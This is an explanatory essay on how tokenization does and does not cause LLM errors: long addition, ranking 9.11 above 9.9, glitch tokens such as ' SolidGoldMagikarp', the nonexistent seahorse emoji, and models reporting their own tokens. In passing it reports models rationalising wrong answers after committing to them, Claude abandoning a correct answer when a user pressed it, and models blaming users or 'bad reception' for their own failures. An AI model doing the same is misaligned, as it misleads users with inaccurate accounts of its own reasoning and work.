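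## Long sums and 9.11 against 9.9: when number tokens cause the error and when they do not

A tokenizer can fit a short number like 36 in one token but has to split longer ones, and it may split the answer to a sum at different places from the numbers being added. In at least one well-studied model, this mismatch caused most of the errors in long addition. There is much weaker evidence that tokenization causes the well-known error of ranking 9.11 above 9.9, though people blame it for that too.

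### How tokenizers split numbers

The tokenizer for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had no special rule for digits, so byte-pair encoding merged only the more frequent digit strings into tokens. Two numbers of the same length could therefore split in different places. For example, 710 may have its own token while 711 does not (Singh and Strouse, 2024, *Tokenization counts*). *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) calls such merging "mathematically destructive" and treats it as a root cause of bad arithmetic, but many developers now use a fixed rule instead.

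Some models receive one token per digit. Singh and Strouse list Google's PaLM, Mistral and the first two generations of Llama, and *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) adds Qwen. The tokenizers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 instead group digits in threes from the left, so 12345 becomes 123 and 45. Grouping from the right would give 12 and 345, as people do when they write 12,345.

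Both rules have drawbacks. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) points out that a single-digit token doesn't show the digit's place value, so the model has to work out from its position whether a 7 means seven or seven million. When digits are grouped from the left, the fourth digit is always in the second token, but *IGC* (2025) notes that the locations of the units, tens and hundreds depend on the number's length.

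This matters when the answer has more digits than the numbers being added, as in 7654321 + 3456789 = 11111110.

| | Groups from the left | Groups from the right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First number | 765, 432, 1 | 7, 654, 321 |
| Second number | 345, 678, 9 | 3, 456, 789 |
| Answer | 111, 111, 10 | 11, 111, 110 |

When digits are grouped from the right, each group of the answer depends on one group from each number and a carry. The last groups give 321 + 789 = 1,110, so the model writes 110 and carries 1. The middle groups give 654 + 456 + 1 = 1,111, so it writes 111 and carries 1. The first groups give 7 + 3 + 1 = 11.

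With groups from the left, the boundaries no longer match. The 765 and 345 count tens of thousands, while the first 111 in the answer counts hundreds of thousands. To get the middle group of the answer, a model has to combine the last digit of each first group (5 and 5) with the first two digits of each second group (43 and 67). It then adds 543 and 567, adds the carry from 21 + 89, and keeps the last three digits of 1,111. The groups would have lined up if the answer had seven digits.

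### Moving the groups with commas

Singh and Strouse tested whether this mismatch causes errors. OpenAI's interface accepted only text, so they couldn't choose the tokens directly. Instead, they put a comma after every third digit from the right, which forces the tokenizer to split the number there. They gave the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same 90 sums with and without the commas. The numbers had seven to nine digits, and each question followed eight solved examples.

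| Model | Plain digits, groups from the left | With commas, groups from the right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4 | 84.4% | 98.9% |

Singh and Strouse also tried spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash marks, to test whether commas helped because they made the questions more like the training text, where long numbers often have them. GPT-3.5 did about as well with 8#302#080, a format hardly anyone uses, as with 8,302,080. Separators also add tokens, which give the model more steps of computation. But extra spaces around the plus and equals signs didn't produce the same improvement, and neither did separators that grouped digits from the left.

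Next, they gave GPT-3.5 a larger set of 1,300 sums and controlled the length of the answer. With plain digits, GPT-3.5 missed only 56 of the 900 sums whose answer was as long as one of the numbers. On the other 400, whose answer was longer than both numbers, its accuracy fell to 8.25 per cent. It made about 420 errors in total, nearly nine-tenths of them on sums with a longer answer. With the digits grouped from the right, it missed 25 of the 1,300.

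On sums with a longer answer, GPT-3.5 always got the first three digits right, but nearly all its wrong answers had an error in the fourth. In the worked sum above, the fourth digit begins the middle group, the first group that needs digits from two different tokens of each number. The position of these errors therefore fits the mismatch, although Singh and Strouse did not find out what the model was computing, and the wrong digits looked haphazard. More carries make a sum harder for a person, but the number of carries had no clear effect on the model.

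GPT-3.5 could also regroup the digits itself, but it did so only when the solved examples showed it how. When the examples repeated the question with commas before answering, the model did nearly as well as when the question already had commas. Writing only the answer with commas helped less, so the larger gain depended on the model first writing the regrouped numbers into its context.

The claim that tokens cause the errors in long sums is well supported. When Singh and Strouse changed how numbers were split into tokens in the same model, nearly all the errors disappeared, and they ruled out the most obvious other explanations. By contrast, models did not count letters any better when Xu and Ma split words into single letters.

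GPT-3.5's error came from where the groups began, so "I see tokens, not digits" would be a poor explanation even here. When the digits were grouped from the right, each group still held up to three digits, and GPT-3.5 added the numbers almost perfectly. *Modular Arithmetic* also gives reason to doubt that multi-digit tokens hide digits from a model. It found digit-by-digit processing inside Llama 3 and OLMo 2, even though both have tokens such as 147. Both models answered at least 99 per cent of the study's simple additions correctly.

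### Long sums in later models

Singh and Strouse found the same weakness in two further versions of GPT-3.5. It was much smaller in the June 2023 version of GPT-4, but grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which they assume is a smaller model. They suggest that larger models learn to overcome a bad grouping of digits.

They also wanted someone to train the same model on the same data with different number tokenizers, to show how the choice affects learning. The AI company Hugging Face did this on a small scale in *From Digits to Decisions* (November 2024), with models of about 1.45 billion parameters. One change, which took a few lines of code, made Llama 3's tokenizer group digits from the right. In a post announcing the work, Hugging Face called the result a "free boost" in arithmetic.

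Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-rithmetic* that OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-5 still groups digits from the left. They tested seven model set-ups, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits, and asked for just the answer. Every model became much less accurate as the numbers grew, except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, and most made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. The version with code sometimes failed to run it or copied the result wrongly.

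Bie and colleagues looked for two kinds of error. In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. For 555,555 + 123,456, shifting the first number one place to the left would give 5,679,006 instead of 679,011. In a close carry error, the model carries when a column adds up to 9, for example by answering 39 to 10 + 19, or fails to carry when a column adds up to 10. Together, the two kinds accounted for 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's.

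The misalignments are related to how numbers are split into tokens. GPT-5 was more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three, so that every token held three digits. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often moved a number by three places, the length of a full token, while the Gemini and Gemma models, which apparently receive one digit per token, usually moved it by one. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's tokenizer, but Bie and colleagues found that the token count rises by one for every three digits. This shows that Claude's tokenizer groups digits in threes, but not whether it starts from the left or the right, because the count is the same either way.

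Single-digit tokens do not solve the problem, though. The models that use them made more misalignment errors overall, and Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may even help a model keep its place. Unlike Singh and Strouse, they didn't change the tokens, so their results link GPT-5's errors to its tokenizer but don't prove that the tokenizer causes them.

Close carry errors seem to have little to do with tokens. Bie and colleagues compared them with a simple model in which each close carry goes wrong independently with probability p. A sum with n close carries then comes out right with probability

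(1 − p)^n.

If the chance p of an error at each close carry were 2 per cent, a model would get a sum with 15 close carries right about 74 per cent of the time. This calculation matched the accuracy of several models fairly well, especially Gemma 3 27B, although some were more reliable at the last close carry than it predicts. Claude Opus 4.1 made mostly carrying errors, so if it attributed a wrong sum to its tokens, it would probably be mistaken.

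*The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) found that some recent models did as well or better when numbers had commas, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently worse with formatted numbers. If Gemini already receives separate digits, commas would add symbols without improving the grouping, which could explain some of the drop. The paper says this can't fully account for it.

### How 9.11 became larger than 9.9

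In July 2024, the singer Sun Nan won 13.8 per cent of an online vote on a Chinese television contest, beating Chanté Moore, who won 13.11 per cent. According to The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024), some viewers mocked the ranking, claiming that 13.11 was larger, and one suggested asking AI. The AI researcher Bill Yuchen Lin and Riley Goodside then drew attention to similar questions on X. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Mistral model all gave 9.11 as larger than 9.9.

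People have offered several explanations:

- **Tokens.** Many tokenizers split 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". A model that compares the last tokens will find that 11 is larger. When Hugging Face reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 still made the mistake, it called tokenization "a possible explanation".
- **Software versions.** Version 3.11 of the programming language Python is newer than version 3.9.
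- **Dates.** In the American style, 9/11 comes two days after 9/9, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 made "9/11" a very common expression.
- **Bible verses.** Verse 11 of a chapter comes after verse 9.

Under each of these explanations, the model treats the digits after the point as a whole number and gives the same wrong answer. The answer alone can't show which explanation is right, and more than one may be. A person who reads 13.11 as larger than 13.8 makes the same mistake without a tokenizer.

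Models can get comparisons like 9.11 against 9.9 wrong even when they receive "11" as two separate digits. In August 2025, a blogger asked ten model set-ups whether 3.11 or 3.9 was larger and published the results as *Which one is larger?* (2025). Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 Coder 30B both failed, although Gemma 3 and the Qwen family use single-digit tokens. These were single trials, but even one such failure is enough to show that the error can happen without a token for "11".

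The same log shows that the token "11" doesn't make the error inevitable either. GPT-5 failed without its thinking mode and succeeded with it, while gpt-oss-20b failed at low and medium reasoning effort and succeeded at high effort. In *ChatGPT*, a thread on a programmers' forum, the chatbot told a user called Gasman that 9.11 was greater than 9.9. Another user suggested asking whether "the number 9.11" was bigger, and with that wording the answer changed to no.

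### Turning off neurons and changing the prompt

Meng, Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce tested the other explanations in *Monitor* (October 2024). They examined Llama 3.1 8B, which often says that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, and found active neurons that they linked to concepts such as dates and Bible verses. When they turned such neurons off, the model made the error less often.

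The experiment is direct evidence that those neurons contribute to the mistake, because the researchers changed the neurons and left the text and its tokens alone. It counts against the idea that the tokens alone determine the answer, though the tokens "9", "." and "11" may still be what activates the neurons. A neuron that researchers associate with Bible verses might also have a more general role, such as putting numbered items in order. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the model confuses decimals with some other kind of numbering than that it confuses them with any particular kind.

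Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, reports that the same model's answer depends on the format of the prompt. The model was always wrong when the question about 9.8 and 9.11 came between "Q:" and "A:", and always right when the prompt left out those labels and ended with "Answer:". Sandoval then copied one layer's attention output from the successful prompt into the failing one, and the answer became correct. Copying in the other direction produced the error.

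If this is right, the way the tokenizer splits the two numbers can't explain the difference, since the split is the same in both prompts. But the study has serious weaknesses:

- Sandoval ran each prompt 1,000 times at a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer every time, so the repetitions add little.
- An appendix gives the "Q:" and "A:" prompt as the one that works, which contradicts the main text.
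- The paper reports error rates such as 95 and 85 per cent for other models after only ten runs each, which is arithmetically impossible.

Sandoval also tested four other pairs of numbers. The model failed on 10.9 and 10.11 in the question-and-answer format but correctly compared 8.7 with 8.12. None of the explanations alone accounts for that correct answer, because 8.12, like 9.11, ends in a two-digit token and would be the later software version or Bible verse. But with so few pairs and such inconsistent reporting, this result is only a reason to test many more pairs.

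*Order Matters in Hallucination* (Xie, 2024) gives independent evidence that the form of a question matters. Claude correctly compared 9.11 and 9.9 when Xie asked in the ordinary way, but got it wrong when Xie told it to answer first and explain afterwards. Xie suggests that a model which commits to an answer too early then produces reasons for it. GPT-5 Chat did something similar when it altered "blueberry" to match its count.

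Tokens might also cause the error by making a model represent the size of numbers poorly. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) tested this idea on small open models with pairs such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Using the models' internal values, a probe identified the larger number more than 90 per cent of the time, but the models themselves answered correctly only 50 to 70 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

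Another probe recovered the size of a number with a typical error of about 2.3 per cent in simple artificial text. That would be accurate enough to separate 9.11 from 9.9, which differ by about 8 per cent, but the error in scientific papers was about 19 per cent, which would be too large. Yuchi and colleagues studied mixed notation, so their results may not carry over to 9.11. But the results show that a model can hold the information needed for a comparison and still give the wrong answer, as Datta and colleagues found with letter counts.

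No study described here has run the most direct test of the token explanation, though it would be simple with an open model. Llama 3.1 has tokens for single digits as well as for "11", so a researcher could feed it 9.11 as "9", ".", "1", "1" and see whether it still ranks 9.11 above 9.9. If this reduced errors across many pairs of numbers, it would show that the two-digit token contributes to them, though the unfamiliar split could also cause new errors.

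### What the models said

There are few published examples of models explaining these errors. In the studies of long sums described here, researchers asked only for answers, so there are no explanations to check. The closest case is Claude's account of adding 36 and 59, but that sum was short and the answer was correct.

For decimals, there are a few transcripts and reports, and most of them contain arguments for an answer instead of causes of a mistake.

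| Model | What it said | Does it correctly name a cause? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, on OpenAI's forum | "Mathematically, 9.11 is greater than 9.9" | No, it gave no cause |
| ChatGPT, in Gasman's thread | 9.11 is slightly larger because "the decimal places matter" | No, this defends the wrong answer |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3, in Xie's examples | Gave the wrong answer and then argued for it | No |
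| Kimi and Baixiaoying, two Chinese chatbots | Corrected themselves and apologised after a user guided them through the steps | None reported |
| GPT-5 with thinking, in *Which one is larger?* | 3.9 is larger as a decimal, but 3.11 is the later software version | Possibly, but it was not explaining an error |

None of these replies mentions tokens. The first row comes from *Issue with Number Comparison in ChatGPT*, whose author wanted OpenAI to improve the comparison. In the second row, ChatGPT was right that decimal places matter, but that reason supports the opposite conclusion, because 9.11 has a 1 in the first decimal place and 9.9 has a 9.

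GPT-5's reply is the most informative. It included a request to clarify whether the user meant decimals or version numbers. The ambiguity is real, and the blogger decided that the test question had been badly designed. The same ambiguity might explain why GPT-5 had failed without thinking, which would fit Transluce's results for Llama. But the reply is not evidence that GPT-5 had observed its own processing, because it could have learned from any programming website that Python 3.11 is newer than 3.9. The blogger planned to ask "which one is larger as decimals?" in a later test. If the version reading caused the error, that wording should make it much less common, even though the tokens for 3.11 and 3.9 stay the same.

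## Rare tokens that a model cannot spell or repeat

The July 2025 LessWrong discussion that gave GPT-4o's token numbers for the strawberry question also describes ChatGPT having trouble spelling "riedenheit", the last ten letters of the German word *Zufriedenheit* (contentment). The poster had looked through the vocabulary and asked ChatGPT to spell entries near the end. Byte-pair encoding merges the most frequent pairs first, so late entries tend to be rare, and a model has had few chances to learn their letters.

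ChatGPT responded to one user as if he had misspelled another word. A second user put "riedenheit" in quotation marks, asked for its letters, and got the spelling of *Zufriedenheit*. When the same user left out the quotation marks, ChatGPT gave the right ten letters. Without the quotation marks, a space comes directly before the string, and the tokenizer splits it into " r", "ieden" and "heit".

| Request | Tokens in the string | Result |
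| --- | --- | --- |
| Spell "riedenheit", in quotation marks | 1 | ChatGPT assumed a misspelling |
| Give only the spelling, with no commentary | 1 | Wrong |
| "Can you spell 'riedenheit' letter-by-letter?" | 1 | Right |
| Write "riedenheit" backwards | 1 | Wrong |
| Spell riedenheit, without quotation marks | 3 | Right |
| Spell "Riedenheit", with a capital | 3 | Right |
| Spell "riedenheit", asked of Gemini | 3 | Right |

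ChatGPT treated "riedenheit" as a misspelling when it was in quotation marks, but spelled it as written without them. A German speaker might suspect a misspelling in either case, since "riedenheit" isn't a word. The single token probably occurs in training text almost only at the end of *Zufriedenheit* and related words, so the model has had little reason to learn to distinguish the token from the whole word.

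Comparing tokenizers helps to test this. Both models received the same ten letters, so if the string were simply too strange to spell, Gemini should have had trouble too. But Gemini may just be better at spelling. Ruling that out would require checking whether Gemini makes the mistake on a string that is one token for Gemini and several for ChatGPT. The post's author couldn't try this because he found no full list of Gemini's vocabulary. The test with "Riedenheit" avoids the problem by using only one model, but the capital letter also makes the string look more like a German noun.

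ChatGPT did spell the single token correctly for one wording of the request, so it must have learned the token's letters. The post's author suggested that it had learned to answer the usual request for a spelling but could not use what it had learned when the request was worded differently. He found that reversing rare tokens was harder, which he attributed to training text containing many spelled-out words but few reversed ones. This fits CUTE's finding that reciting a spelling and using it are separate abilities.

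Another commenter got GPT-3.5 Turbo to reverse "riedenheit" by having it first invent five words that contain the string, spell those words, and then number the letters. GPT-3.5 has a different vocabulary from GPT-4o, so the string may not have been a single token there. Each of these results comes from one trial or very few. Together they suggest that the token made the spelling hard to retrieve, but they contradict the stronger claim that ChatGPT could not spell it.

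### Tokens that hardly occurred in training

*Zufriedenheit* presumably appears many times in a model's training text, but some tokens are far rarer. This is because developers often build the tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another. A string that is common in the first collection gets its own token even if the second hardly contains it. *Fishing for Magikarp*, by Land and Bartolo, defines these glitch tokens as tokens in the vocabulary that are "nearly or entirely absent" from the model's training.

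Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation*, found such tokens by accident in the vocabulary that GPT-2 and GPT-3 shared. They were clustering token embeddings and looking up the token nearest each cluster's centre, expecting it to be typical of the group. Instead, the same few odd strings kept appearing, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space. In GPT-J, the embeddings of these strings were close to the average of all the embeddings. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute".

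They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, using a setting meant to give the same reply every time, and discarded every token it repeated correctly. They gave the few thousand that were left to ChatGPT in lists of 50 and asked it to copy each list, which reduced the number to 374.

They classed about 241 of the 374 as "merely confused". These are mostly pieces of ordinary words that ChatGPT completed, repeating "bsite" as "website" and "ignty" as "sovereignty". "Riedenheit" behaves much like these fragments. The other 133 or so made ChatGPT stall or substitute something unrelated, or drew bizarre replies from GPT-3.

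A commenter traced several of the strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan", to users of a Reddit forum where members count upwards together, one number per comment. These usernames would have been frequent in raw Reddit data, but anyone choosing training text would have good reason to leave out hundreds of thousands of comments that contain only a number. The model may still have seen a little of this text. ChatGPT repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182", and the commenter found other cases where it treated the usernames as numbers.

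### Why the model can neither read nor write them

A token's embedding starts as random values and changes only when the token occurs in training. If the token almost never occurs, the model receives values that it has not learned to interpret.

Writing the token fails for a different reason. To choose its next token, a model gives every token t in the vocabulary a score,

score(t) = h · u_t,

where h is the model's internal state after the last layer and u_t is the token's row in an output table. The scores are then turned into probabilities. In the simplest form of training, each prediction changes the row by

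Δu_t = η (y_t − p_t) h,

where η is the step size, p_t is the probability that the model gave to t, and y_t is 1 if t really came next and 0 if it did not. For a token that never comes next, y_t is always 0, so every step lowers its score in situations like the one just seen. The model learns almost nothing about reading the token and a great deal about not writing it. A commenter under Rumbelow and Watkins's post gave this explanation for GPT-3, adding that whatever GPT-3 had learned about copying text would not extend to tokens it had never needed to copy.

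If the explanation is right, splitting the token differently should help, and it did in at least one case. ChatGPT could handle several numbers written in katakana, a Japanese script, but not the word for "thirty". It handled that word only when a commenter added quotation marks, which broke up the token.

A later GPT-3 model still failed when someone removed the space before "SolidGoldMagikarp", which changes how the string is split into tokens. It returned "solid sectarian". The model probably received "Solid" followed by "GoldMagikarp", which is also a glitch token, so it got the first part right and the second part wrong, as the explanation predicts.

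### What the models said about the strings

None of the published replies names the real cause. Most don't mention a cause at all, but several imply one.

| Model | Reply | Cause it implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | "I can't hear you." | Bad reception |
| GPT-3 | "I don't know what you're talking about" | Missing knowledge, or an unclear user |
| GPT-3 | "You are not authorized to access this information." | A security rule |
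| GPT-3 | "You're a jerk." | None |
| ChatGPT | "you haven't provided enough information for me to understand" | The user left something out |
| ChatGPT | "distribute" | None, since it admitted no problem |

A commenter asked ChatGPT what a certain Japanese string was, and it replied that the question lacked information. The string was a glitch token. When the commenter asked ChatGPT to repeat the question, it wrote only "What is?" In another test, it copied a sentence that contained two such strings and left both out. ChatGPT apparently processed these tokens as if nothing were there, so its reply was wrong about what the user had typed but described fairly well what the model could use.

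"I can't hear you" might be accurate in the same loose way. But people also write that in dialogue when someone asks them to repeat something they missed, and GPT-3 was built to continue text. Rumbelow and Watkins got insults and talk of security clearance from similar requests, so one fitting reply is weak evidence that GPT-3 could report on its input. It would have been useful to send the same requests with nothing between the quotation marks. If GPT-3 had given the same reply, that would suggest it processed the glitch token as a gap.

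Even a model that detected a gap could not have determined the cause, which was a difference between two collections of text. Before February 2023, the web contained little or no explanation of this for a model to learn from. The explanation has since become well known, so a newer model that attributes a failure to an untrained token may only be repeating it.

OpenAI seems to have fixed the problem in ChatGPT by 14 February 2023, within weeks of the discovery, though an older model still produced strange replies after that. Land and Bartolo have since worked on finding such tokens automatically, using the tokenizer, the model's weights and test prompts. Distance from the average embedding would not have been enough to identify them, because Rumbelow and Watkins found the odd tokens as far from the average as possible in the largest GPT-2 model, but close to it in GPT-J.

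### The seahorse emoji

ChatGPT also behaves strangely when someone asks it for a seahorse emoji, but here the trouble begins with the false belief that one exists. SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark* (2025) traces interest in this question to a post on X on 6 September 2025, which showed GPT-5 failing to recognize that there is none. GPT-5 and several other models said that the emoji existed, produced a fish, a horse or a unicorn, wrote that this was wrong, and tried again, sometimes for many lines.

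Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character and emoji, has never included a seahorse, and it declined a proposal for one in 2018 (Emojipedia, *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)*, 2026). Many people still remember seeing one. Sephton (2026), in *Long time no sea*, found a seahorse among the built-in pictures of a 1988 Japanese word processor, where it replaced the dragon in the zodiac. However, few of the people who remember the emoji can have used that machine.

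Theia Vogel's *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025) explains what happens when a model tries to produce a seahorse emoji. Vogel used the logit lens, the method that Datta and colleagues used on letter counts, to see which tokens the intermediate layers favoured. On this account, the layers build up an internal state that combines "seahorse" with "emoji". For a real emoji, such as the horse, the combined state gives the highest score to the matching output. No output matches the seahorse state, but the scoring step still selects an output, which is a near neighbour. Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (2025) quotes a version of this explanation, credited to Brian Huang, in which the neighbour is a fish.

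Once the model has written the fish emoji, that emoji becomes part of its input. The text now has a fish where a seahorse should be, so the model is likely to correct itself and try again. It can detect the mismatch by reading its own output, as GPT-5 Chat could with the b's in "blueberry", but another attempt at the seahorse can't succeed because it runs into the same problem.

Vogel's account explains why models produce the wrong emoji, but not why they first say "yes", a seahorse emoji exists. *llms and the seahorse emoji* (2025) quotes Vogel's suggestion that models may have picked up this belief from people who hold it, or may have inferred it from the many other sea animals that have emoji. A model that had learned that there is no seahorse emoji could say so instead of trying to produce one.

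Models can't produce a seahorse emoji because Unicode doesn't include one. *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) describes the failure as a vocabulary gap, but a tokenizer that starts from bytes can represent any character that has a Unicode number, using several tokens if necessary. A model that read and wrote single bytes would fail in the same way if it also treated the emoji as real. This differs from the failure with " SolidGoldMagikarp", a string that exists but that the model has barely learned, because the model has a usable concept of a seahorse emoji even though there isn't one.

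In September 2025, a commentator named van der Meulen offered a rival explanation based on tokens, according to Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji*. He proposed that the model splits "seahorse" into "sea" and "horse", which leads it towards sea creatures and so to the tropical fish. The split might affect which wrong emoji comes first, but it can't be why the model fails to produce a seahorse emoji, since none exists. His account of the loop is close to Vogel's. He points out that training text often contains a statement followed by a correction, so the model follows its wrong answer with a correction.

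### How models explained the missing seahorse

The models' own explanations were mixed. In a transcript that a user posted online, Claude 4 produced a unicorn and an octopus, then said, correctly, that it didn't think there was a seahorse emoji. When the user asked whether it was sure, it changed its answer, produced a wave and a seal, and said it might not be "correctly recalling or displaying" the emoji. A display fault is easy to rule out, because each emoji in a reply has a Unicode number that doesn't depend on how a screen draws it. Failed recall is a better guess, but there is no seahorse emoji to recall.

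Heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* found that two other chatbots, Gemini and Meta AI, correctly identified a shared false memory. Gemini also correctly explained that AI models hallucinate the emoji, but by its own description this explanation came from discussions on TikTok and Reddit.

By 2026, models were answering the question better. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, GPT-5.4 and four other models all chose "no" from the options yes, no and maybe. Sonar Pro, one of the five, quoted Emojipedia's statement that the emoji has never existed. Each model gave its verdict in a single vote, so the test can't show how often models would go wrong if a user told them to produce the emoji. The question had also become as famous as the one about "strawberry", so an animal that nobody had written about would be a better test.

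Explaining the error didn't always prevent it, though the evidence for this is a single anecdote. A user of a programmers' forum asked ChatGPT why language models believe in the seahorse emoji, and it answered, plausibly, that they learn from people who believe in it. In the same reply, it added as a "fun fact" that Unicode has a seahorse emoji, and began producing the wrong emoji.

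## Asking a model to report its own tokens

If a model's tokenizer is published, anyone can run it to check within seconds whether the model correctly reported the tokens it received. Checking a model's explanation of why it miscounted the r's in "strawberry" requires an experiment. Few other questions about a model's workings have answers that outsiders can compute as exactly as its tokens.

The question also separates knowledge of one particular model from knowledge of language models in general, because tokenizers differ.

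### One word, many tokenizers

*How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compared how different models' tokenizers split the 28-letter word "antidisestablishmentarianism".

| Tokenizer | Tokens |
| --- | --- |
| Fuyu | 4 |
| Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 5 |
| GPT-5, Qwen, OLMo | 6 |
| Mistral's newer tokenizer, Tekken | 7 |
| Mistral's older tokenizer, BERT | 8 |
| Claude 4.5 (estimated) | 8 or 9 |
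| Llama 1 and 2, T5 | 9 |

Claude's number is uncertain because Anthropic doesn't publish the tokenizer. Roberts and colleagues give 8 in their chart and 9 in their text.

A model can't work out how many tokens its own tokenizer uses for "antidisestablishmentarianism" just from knowing that language models use tokens. A common rule of thumb, about four characters per token, gives 28 / 4 = 7, which is right for one tokenizer in the table. Dividing the word by meaning, into anti, dis, establish, ment, arian and ism, gives six parts. GPT-5's tokenizer also gives six, so if GPT-5 answered "six", it might only have counted these parts.

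Asking where the tokenizer cuts the word is a harder test than asking for the number of tokens. The word has 27 gaps between letters, and a tokenizer could in principle cut at any of them, so there are 2²⁷, or about 134 million, ways to divide it. A sensible guesser would never consider most of these, but an exact match is still much better evidence than a correct count.

Tokenizers also change between versions of the same model. Roberts and colleagues found that a short sentence about a fox and a hedgehog takes 18 tokens in Llama 1 and 2, 15 in Llama 3 and 16 in Llama 4. *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 4.7's updated tokenizer turns the same text into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens. If Opus 4.7 had learned about Claude's tokens from text about earlier versions, it would tend to give token counts that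 are too low. Anthropic offers a service that counts tokens for any Claude model, so outsiders can check such an answer without seeing the tokenizer.

### What happens when people ask

There is little controlled evidence on whether models can report their own tokens. The post *Ways training incentivizes and disincentivizes introspection in LLMs* describes an informal trial in which models had to say how many tokens a sentence contained, or write a sentence with a given number. None of the models could do it. They gave plausible numbers that were occasionally right by chance. The post has no figures and doesn't name the models.

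Its author suspects that the models do have the information, because the number of tokens is a very obvious property of the input and developers can train models to keep their answers within a short token limit. But in training, a model asked about itself mostly learns to give the answer that a language model in the training text would give, so it could learn never to use that information.

A commenter doubted the premise, asking what part of training would reward exact counting. A model trained to stay within a token budget only needs an estimate accurate to the nearest few hundred tokens, which is too coarse for a ten-word sentence. The commenter suggested looking for features that track the token count, and guessed that they would appear in some early layers but hardly at all where the model computes its statements about itself. This would be worth trying if the texts had the same number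 of letters. Otherwise, a feature that tracks text length would look like one that tracks tokens.

Published experiments on counting come close to the question without answering it:

- *Can I understand what I create?* (2024) asked models for the total number of words in paragraphs they had written themselves, with lengths from 50 to 149 words. GPT-4 was right 3 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 never was. The paper had expected the task to be fairly simple, since models work through text one token at a time. Both models are old, and words aren't tokens.
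- *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) gave five small Llama and Qwen models lists of ten items, such as "apple" ten times, or nine times with one "banana", and asked for a count. The mismatch in the title resembles what Datta and colleagues found with letters. But a person can count the apples too, so a model could answer correctly without knowing anything about tokens.
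- *Lost in Context* (2026) includes a prompt that does ask for tokens. The model receives a written-out solution to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and has to give the number of tokens in it. Even a close answer would be weak evidence of self-knowledge. A solution for ten discs is a list of 1,023 nearly identical moves, so a model could multiply the number of moves by a typical number of tokens per move.

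None of these provides a score for how well models mark the boundaries between their own tokens.

### A test with several tokenizers

A sound test would use several open models with different tokenizers, such as Llama 3, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. Each model would get the same thousand or so words, in separate conversations, and mark the token boundaries. The tokenizers should split these words differently from one another. Some words should be invented, so that a model can't have read about them.

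The researcher would then score every model's answers against every tokenizer. Let s(m, t) be the share of words that model m divides exactly as tokenizer t does. If model m knows its own tokenizer, two things should be true:

s(m, m) > s(m, t) for every other tokenizer t, and

s(m, m) > s(n, m) for every other model n.

Either comparison alone could mislead. If most web pages about tokens describe Llama 3's tokenizer and all four models have learned from them, every model's answers would fit Llama's tokenizer best, including Llama's own. The second comparison would reveal this. If Qwen is the best of the four at dividing words into likely pieces, it could score higher than the others on its own tokenizer with no information about which tokenizer is its own. The first comparison guards against that, because Qwen's answers might fit Llama's tokenizer just as well.

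Scoring must use the tokens actually in the prompt, because quotation marks around a word can change how the tokenizer splits it, as they do with "strawberry" in GPT-4o.

A model that passed would know how its tokenizer splits words, but it might not be able to tell how a particular word in its input was split. If it had received " strawberry" as a single token thousands of times, it could have stored that fact and simply recalled it when asked. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes a similar uncertainty in work by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making decisions. The models could report the weights accurately, and nobody could have told them the numbers. But Plunkett and colleagues noted that the models might have been drawing on stored self-knowledge instead of observing themselves as they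 decided.

### Splitting the same word in different ways

To find out whether a model can tell how a word arrived, a researcher has to send it in a way the model doesn't expect. The toy vocabulary built earlier from "berry", "merry", "her" and "dry" is enough to show how. Its tokenizer always turns "berry" into the single token 30. But the vocabulary also contains er, ry, erry and all the single letters, so there are six sequences of tokens that spell the word:

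- berry
- b, erry
- b, er, ry
- b, er, r, y
- b, e, r, ry
- b, e, r, r, y

Researchers call the tokenizer's own choice the canonical split and the others non-canonical. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) describes how to pick a split at random so that every valid split is equally likely. The method builds the split one token at a time, choosing each token with a probability proportional to the number of ways to split the rest of the word after it. For "berry", five of the six valid splits begin with "b", so the first token should be "b" five times out of six. Picking between "b" and "berry" with equal chances would produce the canonical split, "berry", half the time instead of one time in six.

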